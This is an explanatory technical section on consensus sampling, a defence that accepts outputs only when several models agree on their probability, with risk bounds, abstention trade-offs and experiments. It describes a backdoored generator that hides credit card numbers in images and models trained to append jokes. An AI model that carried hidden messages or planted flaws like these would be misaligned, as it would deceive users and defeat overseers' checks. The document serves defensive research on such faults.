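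### Consensus sampling

Inspecting an output can't reveal some faults, such as a carefully hidden message or a planted security flaw in a long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, November 2025) proposes comparing the probabilities that several models assign to an output instead of scoring it. If only one model is likely to write a text, that text may contain something only that model would include.

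The method uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. A safe model is one that rarely produces unacceptable outputs. The system has to be able to calculate the probability that each model would write a given output. A run goes as follows:

1. The system picks one of the k models at random and samples an output.
2. It calculates the output's probability under all k models.
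3. It returns the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. Otherwise it starts again, and it abstains after R unsuccessful rounds.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If the three probabilities of an output are in the ratio 3:4:5, the system returns it with probability 3.5/4, or 87.5%. If they are in the ratio 1:1:10,000, the system returns it only 0.03% of the time. An unsafe model gains little by making a harmful output very likely, because the s smallest probabilities limit the chance of acceptance.

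In a single round, the chance of sampling an output is the average of its k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels this average, so the chance of returning the output is just the average of its s smallest probabilities. Let Z be the sum of these averages over all possible outputs. Each round returns something with probability Z, and the system abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R.

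For each output, the average of the s smallest probabilities is at most the average over any s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all unacceptable outputs and over R rounds gives

P(returning an unacceptable output) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

The factor R comes from the union bound. Unlike a calibrated limit, this limit holds for each prompt separately and needs no labels or definition of "unacceptable". The next table uses an assumed rate of one unacceptable output per 10,000 attempts for each safe model.

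| Rounds R | Risk at most | Abstains if Z = 10% | Abstains if Z = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0% | 37% |

These risk limits apply whatever Z is. If Z is known, the designer can replace R with the expected number of rounds, which is at most 1/Z. With Z at 10%, the risk therefore never exceeds 0.1%, however many rounds the system may use.

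The limit is useful only when faults are rare. If even the safest models give a wrong answer to a question 20% of the time, five rounds raise the limit to 100%. Consensus sampling can therefore protect against a model with hidden faults, but it can't replace an acceptance threshold for ordinary mistakes that all the models make.

### Enough safe models, and enough overlap

The risk limit requires at least s safe models, which can be fewer than a majority. With s equal to k, the system always returns the first output it samples, so one bad model in three produces a third of the outputs. A smaller s gives more protection but makes the system abstain more often. With s equal to 1, a single model can block every output by giving zero probability to everything the others write.

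To limit abstention, Kalai and colleagues need a majority of the models to be safe and the safe models' outputs to overlap. The overlap of two models is calculated by taking the smaller of the two probabilities they give each output and adding these up over all outputs. It is 100% if the models are identical and zero if they never produce the same output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 20%, Z is at least 10%, whatever the third model does.

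In a test on images, two sources were ordinary copies of an image generator, and the third hid a credit card number in every image without visibly changing it. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none on 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. Zero failures in 30 prompts is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The two ordinary sources also overlapped completely because they were the same model.

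Different language models overlap much less, especially on long texts. Suppose two models differ only in how often they pick the first of two equally good phrasings: one picks it 50% of the time and the other 60%. If a text contains 1,000 such independent choices, the models' overlap is below 0.7%. If the third model gives zero probability to everything these two write, Z is half the overlap, and the system needs more than 200 rounds for a 50% chance of returning anything. Running that many rounds also multiplies the permitted risk by more than 200.

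Real models may do better than this, because the choices in a text aren't independent. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model tends to continue in the style of the text so far, even if it would have started differently. Overlap is also much higher for yes/no answers, chemical formulas and short facts. For longer outputs, they suggest having large models give brief hints to a small, trusted model that writes the text, but they leave this to future work.

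In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tried consensus sampling on two language models they had trained to end every response with a joke. The two models had also learned to begin their responses with different words. With s set to 1, the method abstained on all 64 requests, because almost every response began with a word that the other model would hardly ever use.

They then applied consensus to one token at a time. At each step, their simplest rule takes the smaller of the two probabilities for every possible next token and rescales the results so they sum to one. This lets the system avoid a disputed word without discarding the whole response. It kept the joke in 305 of 320 responses and never produced either opening word.

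The rescaling keeps the system from abstaining when the models disagree, but each disagreement weakens the limit on risk. If the two models overlap by 99% at a given token, rescaling can raise a token's probability to 1/0.99 times its value under either model. Over 500 such tokens, these factors multiply to about 152, so a text that a safe model would write once in 10,000 attempts could appear in 1.5% of responses.
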